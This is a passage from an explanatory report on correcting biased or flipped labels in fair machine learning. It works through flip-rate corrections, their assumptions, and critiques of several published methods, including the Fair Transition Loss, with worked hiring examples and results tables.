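With the correct estimate of the flip rate, the cut-off is 50%. In the running example, any estimate between 10% and 70% leads to the right decisions, because the cut-off then lies between the weak applicants' 25% chance of being qualified and the strong applicants' 75%. The corrected probabilities are much more sensitive to the estimate. An estimate of 25% gives the strong applicants a 60% chance of being qualified, and an estimate of 55% gives them 100%.

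Errors in the two flip rates can also cancel out. Confident learning and automatic anchor points both estimate rates of 55% and 15%, when the true rates are 40% and 0%. Both pairs differ by 40 points, so the cut-off is exactly right, although the corrected probabilities become 100% for the strong and 0% for the weak. If the estimates have the right sum but the wrong values, their difference must be wrong, which may explain why such estimates did so much damage in Liu and Wang's FairFace experiment.

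The tolerance for errors is smaller when applicants are less clearly divided. Suppose the true probabilities in both groups are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the base rate is still 50%. In group A, whose labels are correct, the best classifier has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. The results in group B depend on the estimate of e1.

| Estimate of e1 in group B | Cut-off on the true probability | TPR | FPR | Error rate |
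|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 83% | 31% | 3% | 36.1% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 61% | 14% | 26.6% |
| 40% (correct) | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25.0% |
| 55% | 37.5% | 86% | 39% | 26.6% |

Even a poor estimate of the flip rate is much better here than no correction. An error of 15 points in the flip rate raises the error rate by only 1.6 points, but it creates a gap of 11 to 14 points between the groups in both TPR and FPR, so an estimate that is good enough for accuracy can still be too rough for equalized odds. Accuracy hardly changes because the people affected are near the cut-off, where either decision is almost equally likely to be wrong.

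## Which assumptions does the recasting need, and what happens when they fail?

Correcting for flipped labels works because the corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. That equality and its use in training depend on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Step of the correction that uses it |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a true label. | A flip rate is a share of the people with a given true label. |
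| The observed label is a corrupted version of the true one, not a measure of something else. | The transition matrix converts one into the other. |
| Given the true label and the group, flips do not depend on other features. | The same two rates apply to everyone in a group. |
| The two flip rates in a group add up to less than 1. | The correction divides by 1 − e1 − e0. |
| The data list everyone's group correctly. | The algorithm looks up the rates by group. |
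| Past decisions did not determine who is in the sample. | The average over the training examples stands in for the average over future cases. |

Estimating the rates takes further assumptions, such as anchor points or equal base rates.

### True labels and stand-ins

Experts sometimes disagree because there is no single right answer. IMA++, a collection of 2,394 skin lesion images, has two to five outlines per image, and some annotators draw tight outlines while others draw loose ones. Someone has to choose one style as the standard before measuring how often the outlines are wrong, and the flip rates then measure departures from that style.

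The second assumption is doubtful whenever the data contain a stand-in for what people want to know. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives the example of a survey that records whether people have been diagnosed with diabetes, but not whether they have it. This case still fits the noise model fairly well, because a diagnosis is a yes-or-no label for the same condition, and someone with undiagnosed diabetes is a positive case labeled negative.

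Medical spending, the stand-in for health needs mentioned earlier, fits much less well. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that relied on this stand-in. They found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because Black patients had less access to care and so the same illness led to lower spending. Spending is an amount rather than a yes-or-no label, so a table of four probabilities can't describe how illness turns into spending. Dividing patients into high and low spenders would produce yes-or-no labels, but the third assumption would then fail because patients near the dividing line would be on the wrong side much more often than others.

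### A causal account of label bias

Mhasawade and colleagues use diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to define when a stand-in is biased. They distinguish two settings:

- A downstream label is an effect of the true one, as when illness leads to spending. It is unbiased if, among people with the same true label, it does not depend on the group.
- An upstream label is a cause of the true one, as when a short-term result affects a long-term one. It is unbiased if, among people with the same observed label, the true label does not depend on the group.

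Flip rates suit only downstream labels. In the diagrams for these, features affect the observed label only through the true one, which is the third assumption in the table above. If the label is upstream, the stable quantities are the contamination rates, a and b. A share q of positive observed labels then corresponds to a true share of

p = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q).

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which cancer patients will be in remission after five years, but it has recorded only whether the tumour shrank after treatment. Of the patients whose tumour shrank, 80% are later in remission, compared with 20% of the others. In half the patients the tumour has a 90% chance of shrinking, and in the other half a 10% chance. Their true chances of remission are therefore 74% and 26%. Both flip rates are 20% overall, but a correction based on them would move the 90% and 10% further apart, to 117%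 and −17%, when they should move closer together.

The diagrams also show when a fairness check on a stand-in label is informative. Mhasawade and colleagues prove that if a score satisfies group sufficiency on the true label, it also does so on an unbiased downstream label. They also prove that if a score satisfies it on an unbiased upstream label, it does so on the true label. They leave the conditions for the converse of each result to future work, but for yes-or-no labels the condition is that the flip rates, or the contamination rates for upstream labels, do not add up to 1.

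In simulations with 10,000 people each, models trained on a biased label looked fair when judged by that label and unfair when judged by the true one. An unbiased label also revealed the unfairness, but it looked smaller when that label was noisier.

This kind of check requires at least one unbiased label, and Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how to detect bias without one. To check medical spending, they use the number of active chronic conditions as the unbiased label. But a condition appears in the data only if doctors diagnose it. If they miss more conditions in Black patients, as happens with dementia, the true gap in health is larger than the measured one.

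The same kind of diagram distinguishes the problem with medical spending from two other common ones. With spending, an arrow runs from race to the observed label without passing through health. When doctors decide whom to test, an arrow also runs from the patient's other features to the label, because those features affect who gets a test. When a bank learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, its labels are correct, but its earlier decisions determined which applicants have labels. Mhasawade and colleagues model only the spending case, though they note that selection and missing outcomes have similar consequences.

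### Patients whom nobody tests

In medical data, untested patients are often labeled healthy. If doctors never test a certain group of patients, every sick patient in that group has a negative label. In that group, e1 is 1 and e0 is 0, so the rates add up to 1 and the labels contain no information.

The group average can hide this. Suppose 20% of the patients in a group are sick, but doctors test only half of the group, chosen by a feature unrelated to the illness. With a perfect test, e1 is 50% for the group, which seems to satisfy the fourth assumption. The correction doubles every probability, so it estimates that 40% of the tested patients and none of the untested ones are sick. The estimated total is right, but the true rate is 20% in both halves. For this reason, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two rates to add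 up to less than 1 for every combination of features, not just on average.

Errors in the group records cause a milder version of the same problem. The skin tones in IMA++, for example, are estimates. In the running example, if 15% of the people listed in group B really belonged to group A, whose labels are correct, the flip rate among those listed in B would be 34%. A correction based on B's true rate of 40% would then be too strong.

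### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Courts learn whether a defendant commits an offence before trial only if they release the defendant. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what one can conclude from such data. Their answer depends on whether outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same features, those whose outcome is known are typical of those whose outcome is unknown.

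To see why this matters, suppose the employer in the running example learns who is qualified in group B only after hiring them.

| Applicants in B | Number | Hired | Qualified among those hired | Qualified in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 400 | 300 | 375 |
| Weak | 500 | 100 | 60 | 125 |

If outcomes were missing at random, the employer could give each weak applicant it hired a weight of 5, to make up for the 400 it did not hire. This gives an estimate of 300 qualified weak applicants, or 60%, so the employer would accept them all. The true share is 25%. The estimate is too high because managers had picked the most promising weak applicants at interview, using impressions that are not in the data.

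Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, between 12% and 92% of the weak applicants (60 to 460 people) could be qualified, and between 60% and 80% of the strong applicants. Accepting the strong applicants is therefore right whatever the missing outcomes are, but the data are not enough to determine whether to accept the weak ones.

Liu, Molinari and Velez develop this reasoning for whole algorithms, measuring accuracy by the error rate and fairness by demographic parity. They give a test of whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available for at least one possible set of missing labels. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of selection, weighting exactly identifies the best available combinations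 of accuracy and fairness. They have not yet published applications to real data.

The employer could also mark everyone it did not hire as unqualified, which would turn the missing labels into flipped ones. But the flip rate would be 20% for qualified strong applicants and 52% for qualified weak ones, so a single rate for the group would not describe both.

### When flips depend on the individual

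Wang and colleagues acknowledge that group-dependent noise is a simplification, and there is good evidence that this assumption often fails. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a statistical test confirmed that the labelling errors in Clothing1M, the set of clothing photographs that Patrini and colleagues used, depend on the individual image. This may be why correcting with a matrix helped so little on that dataset.

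A single flip rate for a group can be inaccurate for the applicants within it. Suppose we change the running example so that assessors judge every strong applicant in group B correctly but overlook 100 of the 125 qualified weak ones. The flip rate is then zero for strong applicants and 80% for weak ones, but 20% (100/500) for the group as a whole.

| Applicants in B | Truly qualified | Positive in the data | Corrected with the group rate |
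|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| Weak | 25% | 5% | 6% |

The correction restores the right total of 500 qualified people but adds most of the missing ones to the strong applicants, where none were missing. This raises the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.020 to 0.035.

The same thing happens to the loss. For a qualified person with features x and a personal flip rate of e1(x), the corrected loss no longer averages to ℓ(t, 1). It averages to

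ℓ(t, 1) + [e1(x) − e1(g)] / [1 − e1(g) − e0(g)] × [ℓ(t, 0) − ℓ(t, 1)].

For the qualified weak applicants, the fraction is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so training treats them mostly as unqualified, which has a large effect on the error counts.

| Rule for group B | Errors on true labels | Errors on observed labels | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 250 | 150 | 62.5 |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 400 | 500 |
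| Accept everyone | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Accept the weak | 750 | 850 | 937.5 |

The best rule still ranks first, so the employer would make the right hiring decisions. But if it used the same scores to interview everyone with at least a 20% chance of being qualified, it would interview the weak applicants in group A, who score 25%, but not those in group B, who score 6%, so a quarter of B's qualified applicants would not get an interview.

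Hiring decisions also go wrong if weak-looking applicants are better than they seem. If 60% of the weak applicants in B were qualified and assessors overlooked 80% of those, 12% would have positive labels. The group's flip rate would be 36%, and the correction would put the qualified share at 19% for weak applicants and 116% for strong ones. The employer would then reject weak applicants it should accept. An impossible probability like 116% is a sign that the noise model or the estimated rates are wrong, but the milder example produced none.

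Separate flip rates for strong and weak applicants would solve the problem, since 5%/(1 − 0.8) = 25%, but the observed 5% is consistent with any flip rate up to 95%. *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) makes the task easier by assuming that a person's flip rate does not depend on the true label, which leaves one rate per person to estimate. With the right rates, its corrected loss again leads to the classifier for the true labels. But this model does not suit one-sided discrimination. Equal flip rates below one half in both directions always move the share of positive labels towards 50%, whereas the assessors here moved it from 25% to 5%.

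### Personal flip rates and causal diagrams

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise*, let both flip rates vary from person to person. One of their methods gives each example a weight equal to the true probability of its label divided by the observed one. For a positive label, the weight is

[q(x) − e0(x)] / {[1 − e1(x) − e0(x)] × q(x)},

where q(x) is the probability of a positive label for people with features x. In the changed example, each positive label of a weak applicant in B counts 0.25/0.05 = 5 times and each negative one 0.75/0.95 ≈ 0.79 times. The 25 positive and 475 negative labels then have total weights of 125 and 375, which are the true counts.

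The fairness constraint that goes with these weights brings back the assumption that Wu and colleagues set out to drop. To impose equalized odds, they estimate the true positive rate from personal flip rates averaged within each group. For the rule "accept the strong", the formula gives 94%, the same as the observed rate, when the true value is 75%. Adding up the corrected probabilities of the people the rule accepts would give the right answer. Wu and colleagues report no test of this constraint.

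Wu and colleagues tested forward correction, using personal matrices, in combination with demographic parity, which needs no such estimate. They suggest approximating the matrices in practice by building them from simpler matrices for parts of each example. With approximate matrices, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the classifier for the true labels.

The other method, Robust Counterfactually Fair Classification (RCFC), aims for counterfactual fairness, which means that a prediction would stay the same if the person's group had been different. It starts from a causal diagram. For the Adult income data, the diagram is based on the assumption that gender affects features such as marital status and type of work, but not age, race or country of origin. It also includes a hidden background variable that affects both kinds of features, and true income depends only on that variable, age,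 race and country of origin. A neural network learns the hidden variable and the true label together by trying to reconstruct the observed data from them.

Wu and colleagues added artificial instance-dependent flips to two datasets. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Adult, 10% flips | Adult, 40% flips | Bank Marketing, 10% flips | Bank Marketing, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 51.2% | 84.5% | 56.3% |
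| Demographic parity, no correction | 69.5% | 49.9% | 87.2% | 57.2% |
| Demographic parity, forward correction | 70.0% | 51.4% | 87.2% | 60.7% |
| RCFC | 74.7% | 73.0% | 88.8% | 86.4% |

Giving everyone the more common label would be about 76% accurate on Adult and 89% on Bank Marketing. No method beat that on Adult, and RCFC only matched it on Bank Marketing, which weakens the evidence that RCFC is robust. The design may explain these results, because the network infers the hidden variable from the features that gender does not affect, so its predictions on Adult use only age, race and country of origin. At a 10% flip rate, forward correction clearly improved fairness on Adult, raising the lower acceptance rate from 30% to 42% of the higher one. At a 40% flip rate, the improvement was less than one percentage point.

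The hidden label that RCFC learns is not guaranteed to be the true one. Wu and colleagues argue that the causal diagram helps identify the flip rates, but the diagram is itself an assumption. For example, they removed the arrow from gender to true income to make the classifier fair.

### A small set of verified labels

Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, obtain the missing information by checking some of the labels. Their setting is a hospital where software assigns diagnoses and a clinician reviews a small sample of patient records. The reviewed cases, which they call the alignment set, must include both right and wrong labels.

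The method trains two networks. One predicts the true label from a person's features, and the other predicts whether the observed label is correct. The method first trains both on the alignment set, then alternates between them on all the data, weighting each unverified label by the probability that it is correct. It also gives extra weight to groups with many doubtful labels, because they would otherwise lose influence.

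Tjandra and Wiens state that if the second network's estimates are accurate, the expected loss on the unverified data equals the loss on the true labels, but this is not true in general. The weights reduce the influence of wrong labels without correcting them, so the result is the average loss over correctly labeled people, who may not be typical of the group. In the changed example, 375 of the 475 negative labels of weak applicants in B are correct. The weighted data contain 25 positives and 375 negatives, so only 6% of the weak applicants look qualified, the same as with the group rate. Counting each doubtful negative as partly positive would fix this.

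The verified labels partly offset the problem because they stay in the training loss throughout and show the right share of qualified weak applicants. When Tjandra and Wiens added the parts of the method one at a time, keeping the verified labels in the second stage brought the largest improvement.

The tests of the method used five prediction tasks with artificially flipped labels. Each person's risk of mislabelling depended on their features, and everyone above a certain risk got the wrong label. For these people, both flip rates are 1 and add up to 2, so an algorithm without verified labels would learn the opposite of the truth. All the rival methods therefore received the verified labels too.

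The main measure combines the AUC with a score for equalized odds across all cut-offs. For predicting acute respiratory failure in intensive care, the method scored 0.84 and the next best 0.81, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The alignment set for this task was 2% of the training data, or about 250 hospital stays, about 11 of which would have involved respiratory failure. Across the tasks, performance declined noticeably only when the set was 3% of the training data or less. The method also tolerated an unrepresentative set, as long as the minority group made up between 20% and 80% of it. On simulated data, it was the most robust method until the flip rate in the minority group reached 80%.

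These results are encouraging for settings where the people who check the labels do not share the original bias.

### Changing labels that look out of place

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, change suspicious labels before training. GFLC, or Graph-based Fairness-aware Label Correction, links each person to the ten others with the most similar features and calculates a score from three parts:

- how uncertain a classifier is about the person (weight 0.2);
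- how strongly the person's label disagrees with those of similar people (weight 0.6);
- how much changing the label would bring the groups' shares of positive labels together (weight 0.2).

It then changes the labels with the highest scores until each group's share of positives should be within 5% of the overall share.

This approach can't find errors that are common among similar people. In the changed example, the overlooked weak applicants get low scores because they have the same negative label as most people like them. The few weak applicants whose qualifications the assessors recognised get high scores. Under the formula for the number of changes, 28 negative labels would become positive and 28 positive labels would become negative. At best, this would correct the labels of 28 of the 100 overlooked applicants. All 28 changes to positive labels would create new errors, because every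 positive label in the example is correct.

Sulaiman and Roy compared GFLC with Fair-OBNC, an earlier label-correction method, on a dataset of one million bank account applications. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent, and age was the protected attribute. The table shows the AUC.

| Flip rate | GFLC | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

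GFLC also kept the two age groups' rates of positive predictions nearly equal at every cut-off. The paper describes the noise as instance-dependent, but the artificial flips depended only on the age group. The researchers had shuffled the age column beforehand, so both groups had the same true rate of fraud. Demographic parity was therefore correct by design, and the flips created the difference between the groups. The results for Fair-OBNC are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings, while GFLC used one fixed setting, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Sulaiman and Roy offer no guarantee that the changed labels approach the true ones, even with unlimited data.

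### Shifted boundaries in images

In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour. Each pixel has a yes-or-no label, and annotation errors can be described as flips of these labels, though they tend to lie along the edge of the object. Suppose an annotator draws a square of 100 by 100 pixels five pixels too small on every side. The drawn square contains 8,100 pixels instead of 10,000, a flip rate of 19%. If the annotator always does this, the rate is 100% in a band along the edge and zero everywhere else. Correcting with the average rate would give the inner pixels a probability of 123% and leave the missing band at zero.

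*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests what happens when such errors affect only one group. In a dataset of 30,000 face images, the researchers shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and annotated areas, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap between men and women, observed labels | Gap, true labels |
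|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Judged by the observed labels, the model seemed to become slightly fairer as the bias grew, while the true gap tripled.

The researchers also adapted confident learning to pixels, so that an auditor can look for such bias without true labels. The estimated error rate for women was 3% with correct outlines, 9% when a quarter were too small and 15% when half were, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The method also detected that the women's outlines were too small rather than too large. But when all the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw them too small.

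Their remedy treats the bias as a difference in drawing style. The network learns a separate adjustment for each group, then makes every prediction with the adjustment for a reference group, whose outlines the researchers consider more reliable. Each cell in the next table shows the average overlap, then the gap between groups, both measured against reference outlines. For the skin lesions, half of the images with darker skin had loose outlines.

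| Method | Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | Faces, all of women's outlines shrunk | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% / 5.5 | 82.5% / 21.0 | 81.7% / 19.6 |
| Bootstrapping, a loss for noisy labels | 92.8% / 5.8 | 82.5% / 21.1 | 80.2% / 14.7 |
| Style of a chosen reference group | 96.8% / 0.5 | 89.0% / 8.9 | 85.8% / 6.7 |
| Style of an automatically selected group | 93.7% / 4.2 | 85.3% / 16.1 | 87.4% / 6.2 |

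Learning the style worked much better than treating the errors as noise, though the comparison did not include a loss corrected with a transition matrix. On a third dataset, of cell images with subtle differences in style, the gap fell only from 4.4 to 3.6 points.

This method relies on a judgment about which group has the better outlines instead of the theoretical guarantee of a corrected loss. Automatic selection picks the group that the network learns more easily as the reference group, but that group may have easier images rather than better outlines. If every group's outlines are biased, the method can reproduce the reference group's errors in all groups.

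## Can transition matrices make a classifier fairer when no label was recorded wrongly?

Suppose every label in the running example is correct, so there are no flips to undo. Only 45% of the strong applicants and 15% of the weak ones in group B are qualified, because the schools in their neighbourhood were bad. Someone may still think it unjust that a classifier trained on these labels rejects everyone in group B.

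De Mello Canalli's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Loss and Penalty for Fair Machine Learning*, adapts forward correction to cases where no label was recorded wrongly. The resulting method, the Fair Transition Loss, uses a transition matrix for each group, but De Mello Canalli states explicitly that the thesis does not describe discrimination as noise.

### How unfairness differs from noise

Noise changes a person's recorded label but not the true value. If an assessor marks a qualified woman as unqualified, she is still qualified. De Mello Canalli argues that unfairness can change both, because it acts on the social conditions that produce the true value. For example, if an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work and the census records her income correctly, the label "earns $50,000 or less" is accurate but results from discrimination.

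The second reason in De Mello Canalli's thesis is that noise is random and unintentional, while bias has historical roots and may be deliberate. This is less convincing, because a flip rate can also describe deliberate rejections. De Mello Canalli accepts, too, that noise and bias overlap, since labelling errors that are more common in one group are a source of bias.

One could try to keep using the noise model by redefining the true label as the one a person would have had under fair conditions. The flip rate would then be the share of people who would have been qualified under those conditions but are not. This rate is hard to estimate, because rechecking rejected applicants cannot reveal who would have been qualified after better schooling. Asking several assessors doesn't help either, because careful assessors will all give the same correct label, which suggests a flip rate of zero.

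### A matrix for each group

The Fair Transition Loss has two parameters per group, a promotion rate and a demotion rate, which replace the flip rates e1 and e0 in the transition matrix.

| | Recorded label favourable | Recorded label unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Fair label favourable | 1 − promotion rate | promotion rate |
| Fair label unfavourable | demotion rate | 1 − demotion rate |

With two groups, this makes four parameters, because the privileged and protected groups each have a promotion rate and a demotion rate. The rates are named for their effect on the classifier. When a group's promotion rate is high, the algorithm treats many of its unfavourable labels as if they should have been favourable, which raises the group's scores.

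As in forward correction, the matrix for a person's group turns the network's score p for the favourable class into a predicted probability of a favourable recorded label,

(1 − promotion rate) × p + demotion rate × (1 − p),

and an ordinary logarithmic loss compares the result with the recorded label.

Suppose a strong applicant from group B is correctly labelled unqualified, and the network gives them a score of 0.75. If group B has a promotion rate of 40% and a demotion rate of zero, the predicted probability of a favourable label is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Because the label is unfavourable, the loss is −ln(0.55) ≈ 0.60, compared with −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39 without the matrix. The arithmetic is the same as in correcting for a 40% flip rate, so training again settles on a score of 0.75 for the strong applicants in B. The classifier therefore accepts them, although fewer than half are qualified.

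De Mello Canalli also carries over the guarantee for forward correction, proving that the best classifier under the new loss is the one that ordinary training would find on the fair labels. But the proof assumes that everyone has an "unknown fair class" and that the matrix correctly links it to the recorded label. If the rates in the matrix are chosen some other way, the theorem doesn't guarantee a fair result.

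### Tuning the rates

The rates do come from somewhere else. De Mello Canalli treats them as settings to tune, like the other settings of a neural network. A search program tries 100 combinations, trains a network with each, and keeps the one with the highest value of

performance − fairness violation

on validation data. Performance is either accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for random ones and −1 for completely reversed ones. The violation is the gap between the groups under demographic parity or equal opportunity or, for equalized odds, the average of its two gaps.

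The table applies this to the example, using accuracy and demographic parity. All rates are zero except group B's promotion rate.

| Promotion rate in B | Rule for B | Overall accuracy | Gap in acceptance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Reject everyone | 72.5% | 50 points | 0.225 |
| 10% to 70% | Accept the strong | 70% | 0 points | 0.70 |
| Above 70% | Accept everyone | 52.5% | 50 points | 0.025 |

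The search would pick some rate between 10% and 70%, with no basis for choosing 40% over 20%. It would pick the same rate if the labels were wrong, as in the original example, because the data would be identical.

On real data, the tuned rates vary widely with the goal. The next table shows the rates the thesis reports for the Adult income data. Each cut-off is the probability of a recorded high income above which the classifier predicts a high income. The cut-offs follow from the threshold formula for known flip rates, (1 − e1 + e0)/2, and assume that the network can fit each group's labels well.

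| Goal | Women: promotion / demotion | Men: promotion / demotion | Cut-off, women | Cut-off, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, demographic parity | 87.8% / 4.3% | 7.6% / 5.6% | 8% | 49% |
| MCC, equal opportunity | 57.5% / 32.9% | 45.5% / 29.2% | 38% | 42% |
| MCC, equalized odds | 43.2% / 0.5% | 16.5% / 3.7% | 29% | 44% |
| Accuracy, demographic parity | 44.6% / 2.3% | 11.0% / 47.0% | 29% | 68% |
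| Accuracy, equal opportunity | 53.0% / 31.1% | 32.6% / 38.9% | 39% | 53% |
| Accuracy, equalized odds | 9.4% / 22.8% | 28.6% / 49.7% | 57% | 61% |

The women's promotion rate ranges from 9% to 88%, depending on which metric someone wants to improve. A rate of labelling errors would not vary this way, so the rates are better understood as a way of setting a different cut-off for each group. De Mello Canalli instead takes them as evidence that the method describes the bias in the dataset according to the chosen definition of fairness.

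### Results on four datasets

The experiments used Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit. The protected groups were women in Adult and German Credit, people under 25 in Bank Marketing, and non-white defendants in COMPAS. Pairing each of two performance measures with each of three fairness metrics gave six objectives, or 24 scenarios across the four datasets. In each scenario, de Mello Canalli tuned every method with the same number of trials and tested it on a fifth of the data, repeating the whole process 15 times with new random splits.

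The thesis used a significance test called Almost Stochastic Order to compare the 15 values for the Fair Transition Loss with each rival's. The test produces a number between 0 and 1, and the thesis counts anything below 0.5 as a win. The last two columns show how many of 12 comparisons the Fair Transition Loss won.

| Rival | How it works | Wins, MCC | Wins, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | Ordinary loss, no fairness method | 9 | 6 |
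| Adversarial Debiasing | A second network tries to guess the group, and the first learns to prevent it | 10 | 7 |
| Prejudice Remover | Penalises dependence between predictions and group | 9 | 5 |
| Gerry Fair Classifier | Looks for unfairness in subgroups that combine several attributes | 10 | 5 |
| Adaptive Priority Reweighting | Gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary | 6 | 2 |

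That makes 69 wins in 120 comparisons, 44 with MCC and 25 with accuracy. The other 51 are not necessarily losses, because the table reports the test in only one direction.

The method had the highest average in 10 of the 24 scenarios and tied for first in one more, although the thesis says that it achieved the best result in most scenarios. Adaptive Priority Reweighting had the highest average in nine. The next table compares the two methods on Adult when the goal included accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy, then the fairness violation in percentage points.

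| Fairness metric | Plain network | Fair Transition Loss | Adaptive Priority Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 85.1% / 18.4 | 82.8% / 1.4 | 82.2% / 1.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 85.0% / 8.4 | 84.2% / 3.4 | 83.7% / 2.9 |
| Equalized odds | 84.9% / 9.7 | 82.6% / 3.9 | 84.7% / 1.8 |

Both methods reduced the violation considerably. Neither was clearly better overall, but the Fair Transition Loss was more dependable. On COMPAS, Adaptive Priority Reweighting left gaps of more than 60 points in acceptance rates when the goal was demographic parity, while the Fair Transition Loss left gaps of 6 and 10 points.

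Some of the COMPAS comparisons are suspect, because the plain network and Prejudice Remover were right only about 35% of the time. The thesis suggests that the models were too small for a dataset with 401 features, but a small model should do no worse than guessing, and reversing these predictions would make them right about 65% of the time. When de Mello Canalli reran the plain network for a later experiment, its accuracy was about 65%, as if the labels had been reversed in the first run. In the new run, the Fair Transition Loss still had the higher average for all six COMPAS objectives, and for 22 of the 24 scenarios overall. Its advantage over the plain network therefore looks real, but its six wins over Prejudice Remover on COMPAS are weak evidence that it is the better method.

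A plain network is also easy to beat on a score that rewards fairness, because it isn't trained to be fair. The Bank Marketing results are more uncertain still because each test set contained only about 170 people under 25, who make up less than 3% of the dataset. If they subscribed at the overall rate, about 22 of them had a positive label, so changing a few predictions could change their true positive rate considerably.

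The stronger results with MCC may come partly from the matrices lowering the cut-off for everyone, which can raise the MCC when positives are rare. De Mello Canalli's thesis attributes them instead to the matrices' ability to capture the bias in each dataset. In Bank Marketing, only 13% of labels are positive. With MCC and demographic parity as the goal, the Fair Transition Loss reached an MCC of 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the plain network, while reducing the gap from 10 points to 4. In Adult, all three MCC goals led to cut-offs below 50% for both men and women. The experiments did not include a plain network with one tuned cut-off for everyone, which would show how much of the gain comes from lowering the cut-off.

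### Who bears the extra errors

Fairness methods can harm the people they are meant to help. To check for this, de Mello Canalli raised only the protected group's promotion rate and kept the other three rates at zero. On all four datasets, the classifier missed fewer of the protected group's positives as the rate rose. It also produced more false positives, mainly in the same group. Other error rates stayed fairly stable until the promotion rate reached about 95%, where the cut-off would be only 2.5%.

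The thesis concludes that the method promotes fairness without harming either group. Whether that is true depends on what a false positive means for the person who receives it. An applicant may benefit from a job offer that the recorded label would not have supported, but a borrower who gets an unaffordable loan may be worse off. The error rates also come from the training data, so they don't show what the trade-off would be for new people.

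### An earlier use of noise methods for fairness

De Mello Canalli describes the thesis as the first work, to the author's knowledge, to use label noise techniques directly to address unfairness, and says that earlier studies dealt with the effects of noisy data on fair learning. But Zhang and colleagues had already taken this approach in 2021 with B-FARL, which the thesis does not cite. They wrote that they solve the fairness problem by treating label bias and selection bias "as a special type of label noise", with flip rates that depend on the group. They distinguished their work from that of Wang and colleagues in much the same way, as a fairness problem approached through noise rather than a noise problem that affects fairness.

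B-FARL also adjusts its weights during training instead of estimating flip rates, so that part of the Fair Transition Loss was not new either. The Fair Transition Loss differs in that it tunes a forward-correction matrix for each group against a chosen fairness metric and does not require the recorded labels to be wrong. In B-FARL, Zhang and colleagues assume that discrimination flipped a fair label.

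### What justifies a particular setting

Under the noise model, a flip rate of 40% is a factual claim that a careful check of rejected applicants could refute. A tuned promotion rate of 40% is instead justified only by its score on the chosen objective, so anyone who rejects that objective has no reason to accept the rate.

The objective is open to dispute because it subtracts the violation from performance with equal weight, so one percentage point of accuracy counts as much as one point of the fairness gap. In the schooling example, this means giving up 2.5 points of accuracy to remove a gap of 50 points, which many people would accept. But nothing in the data supports weighting the two equally, and de Mello Canalli says that other problems may need a different formula.

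The choice of metric matters even more when the labels accurately record an unjust situation. Equal opportunity compares only people with positive labels, so it ignores those whom bad schools kept from becoming qualified. Equalized odds includes them, but only as people whose correct label is negative. Demographic parity counts them as people who might be accepted, but the performance half of the objective still rewards predictions that match the labels.

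A defender of the method can reply that users of the Fair Transition Loss at least make this choice openly, because anyone can see and question the metric and its weight. Someone who assumes equal base rates to calculate a flip rate also makes a moral judgment, but may present the result as a fact about mistakes in the data. De Mello Canalli stresses that choosing a definition of fairness is not purely technical, and that the people affected should take part.

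AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes a method that makes a dataset fairer by adding or removing examples. It involves a similarly explicit choice, because experts can set a nonzero target for the difference between groups if they judge that part of it reflects a genuine pattern in society rather than discrimination. A user of the Fair Transition Loss could do the same by penalising the distance from such a target instead of the whole gap.

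This defence works only if the user publishes the objective with the rates. Someone who saw only the 87.8% promotion rate for women in Adult could easily mistake it for an estimate of how often the census recorded a high-earning woman's income as low.

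## How does correcting for flips compare with imposing a fairness constraint?

In the running example, correcting for flips and imposing a fairness constraint produce the same hiring decisions. However, the two approaches need different information and can produce different decisions if the example changes. The table compares three methods from earlier sections.

| | Corrected loss | Training under equal opportunity | Jiang and Nachum's weights |
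|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Flips depend only on the true label and the group | The best rule has the same TPR in both groups on the recorded labels | The true labels satisfy the chosen definition of fairness, and the recorded ones are as close to them as the bias allows |
| What the user must supply | Each group's flip rates | The constraint | The constraint |
| What changes in training | The loss | The set of allowed classifiers | The weight of each example |
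| What comes out | Decisions and probabilities | Decisions | Decisions and probabilities |

All three require knowing everyone's group during training. The minimax method of 2026 falls in between because it needs only a range of possible flip rates.

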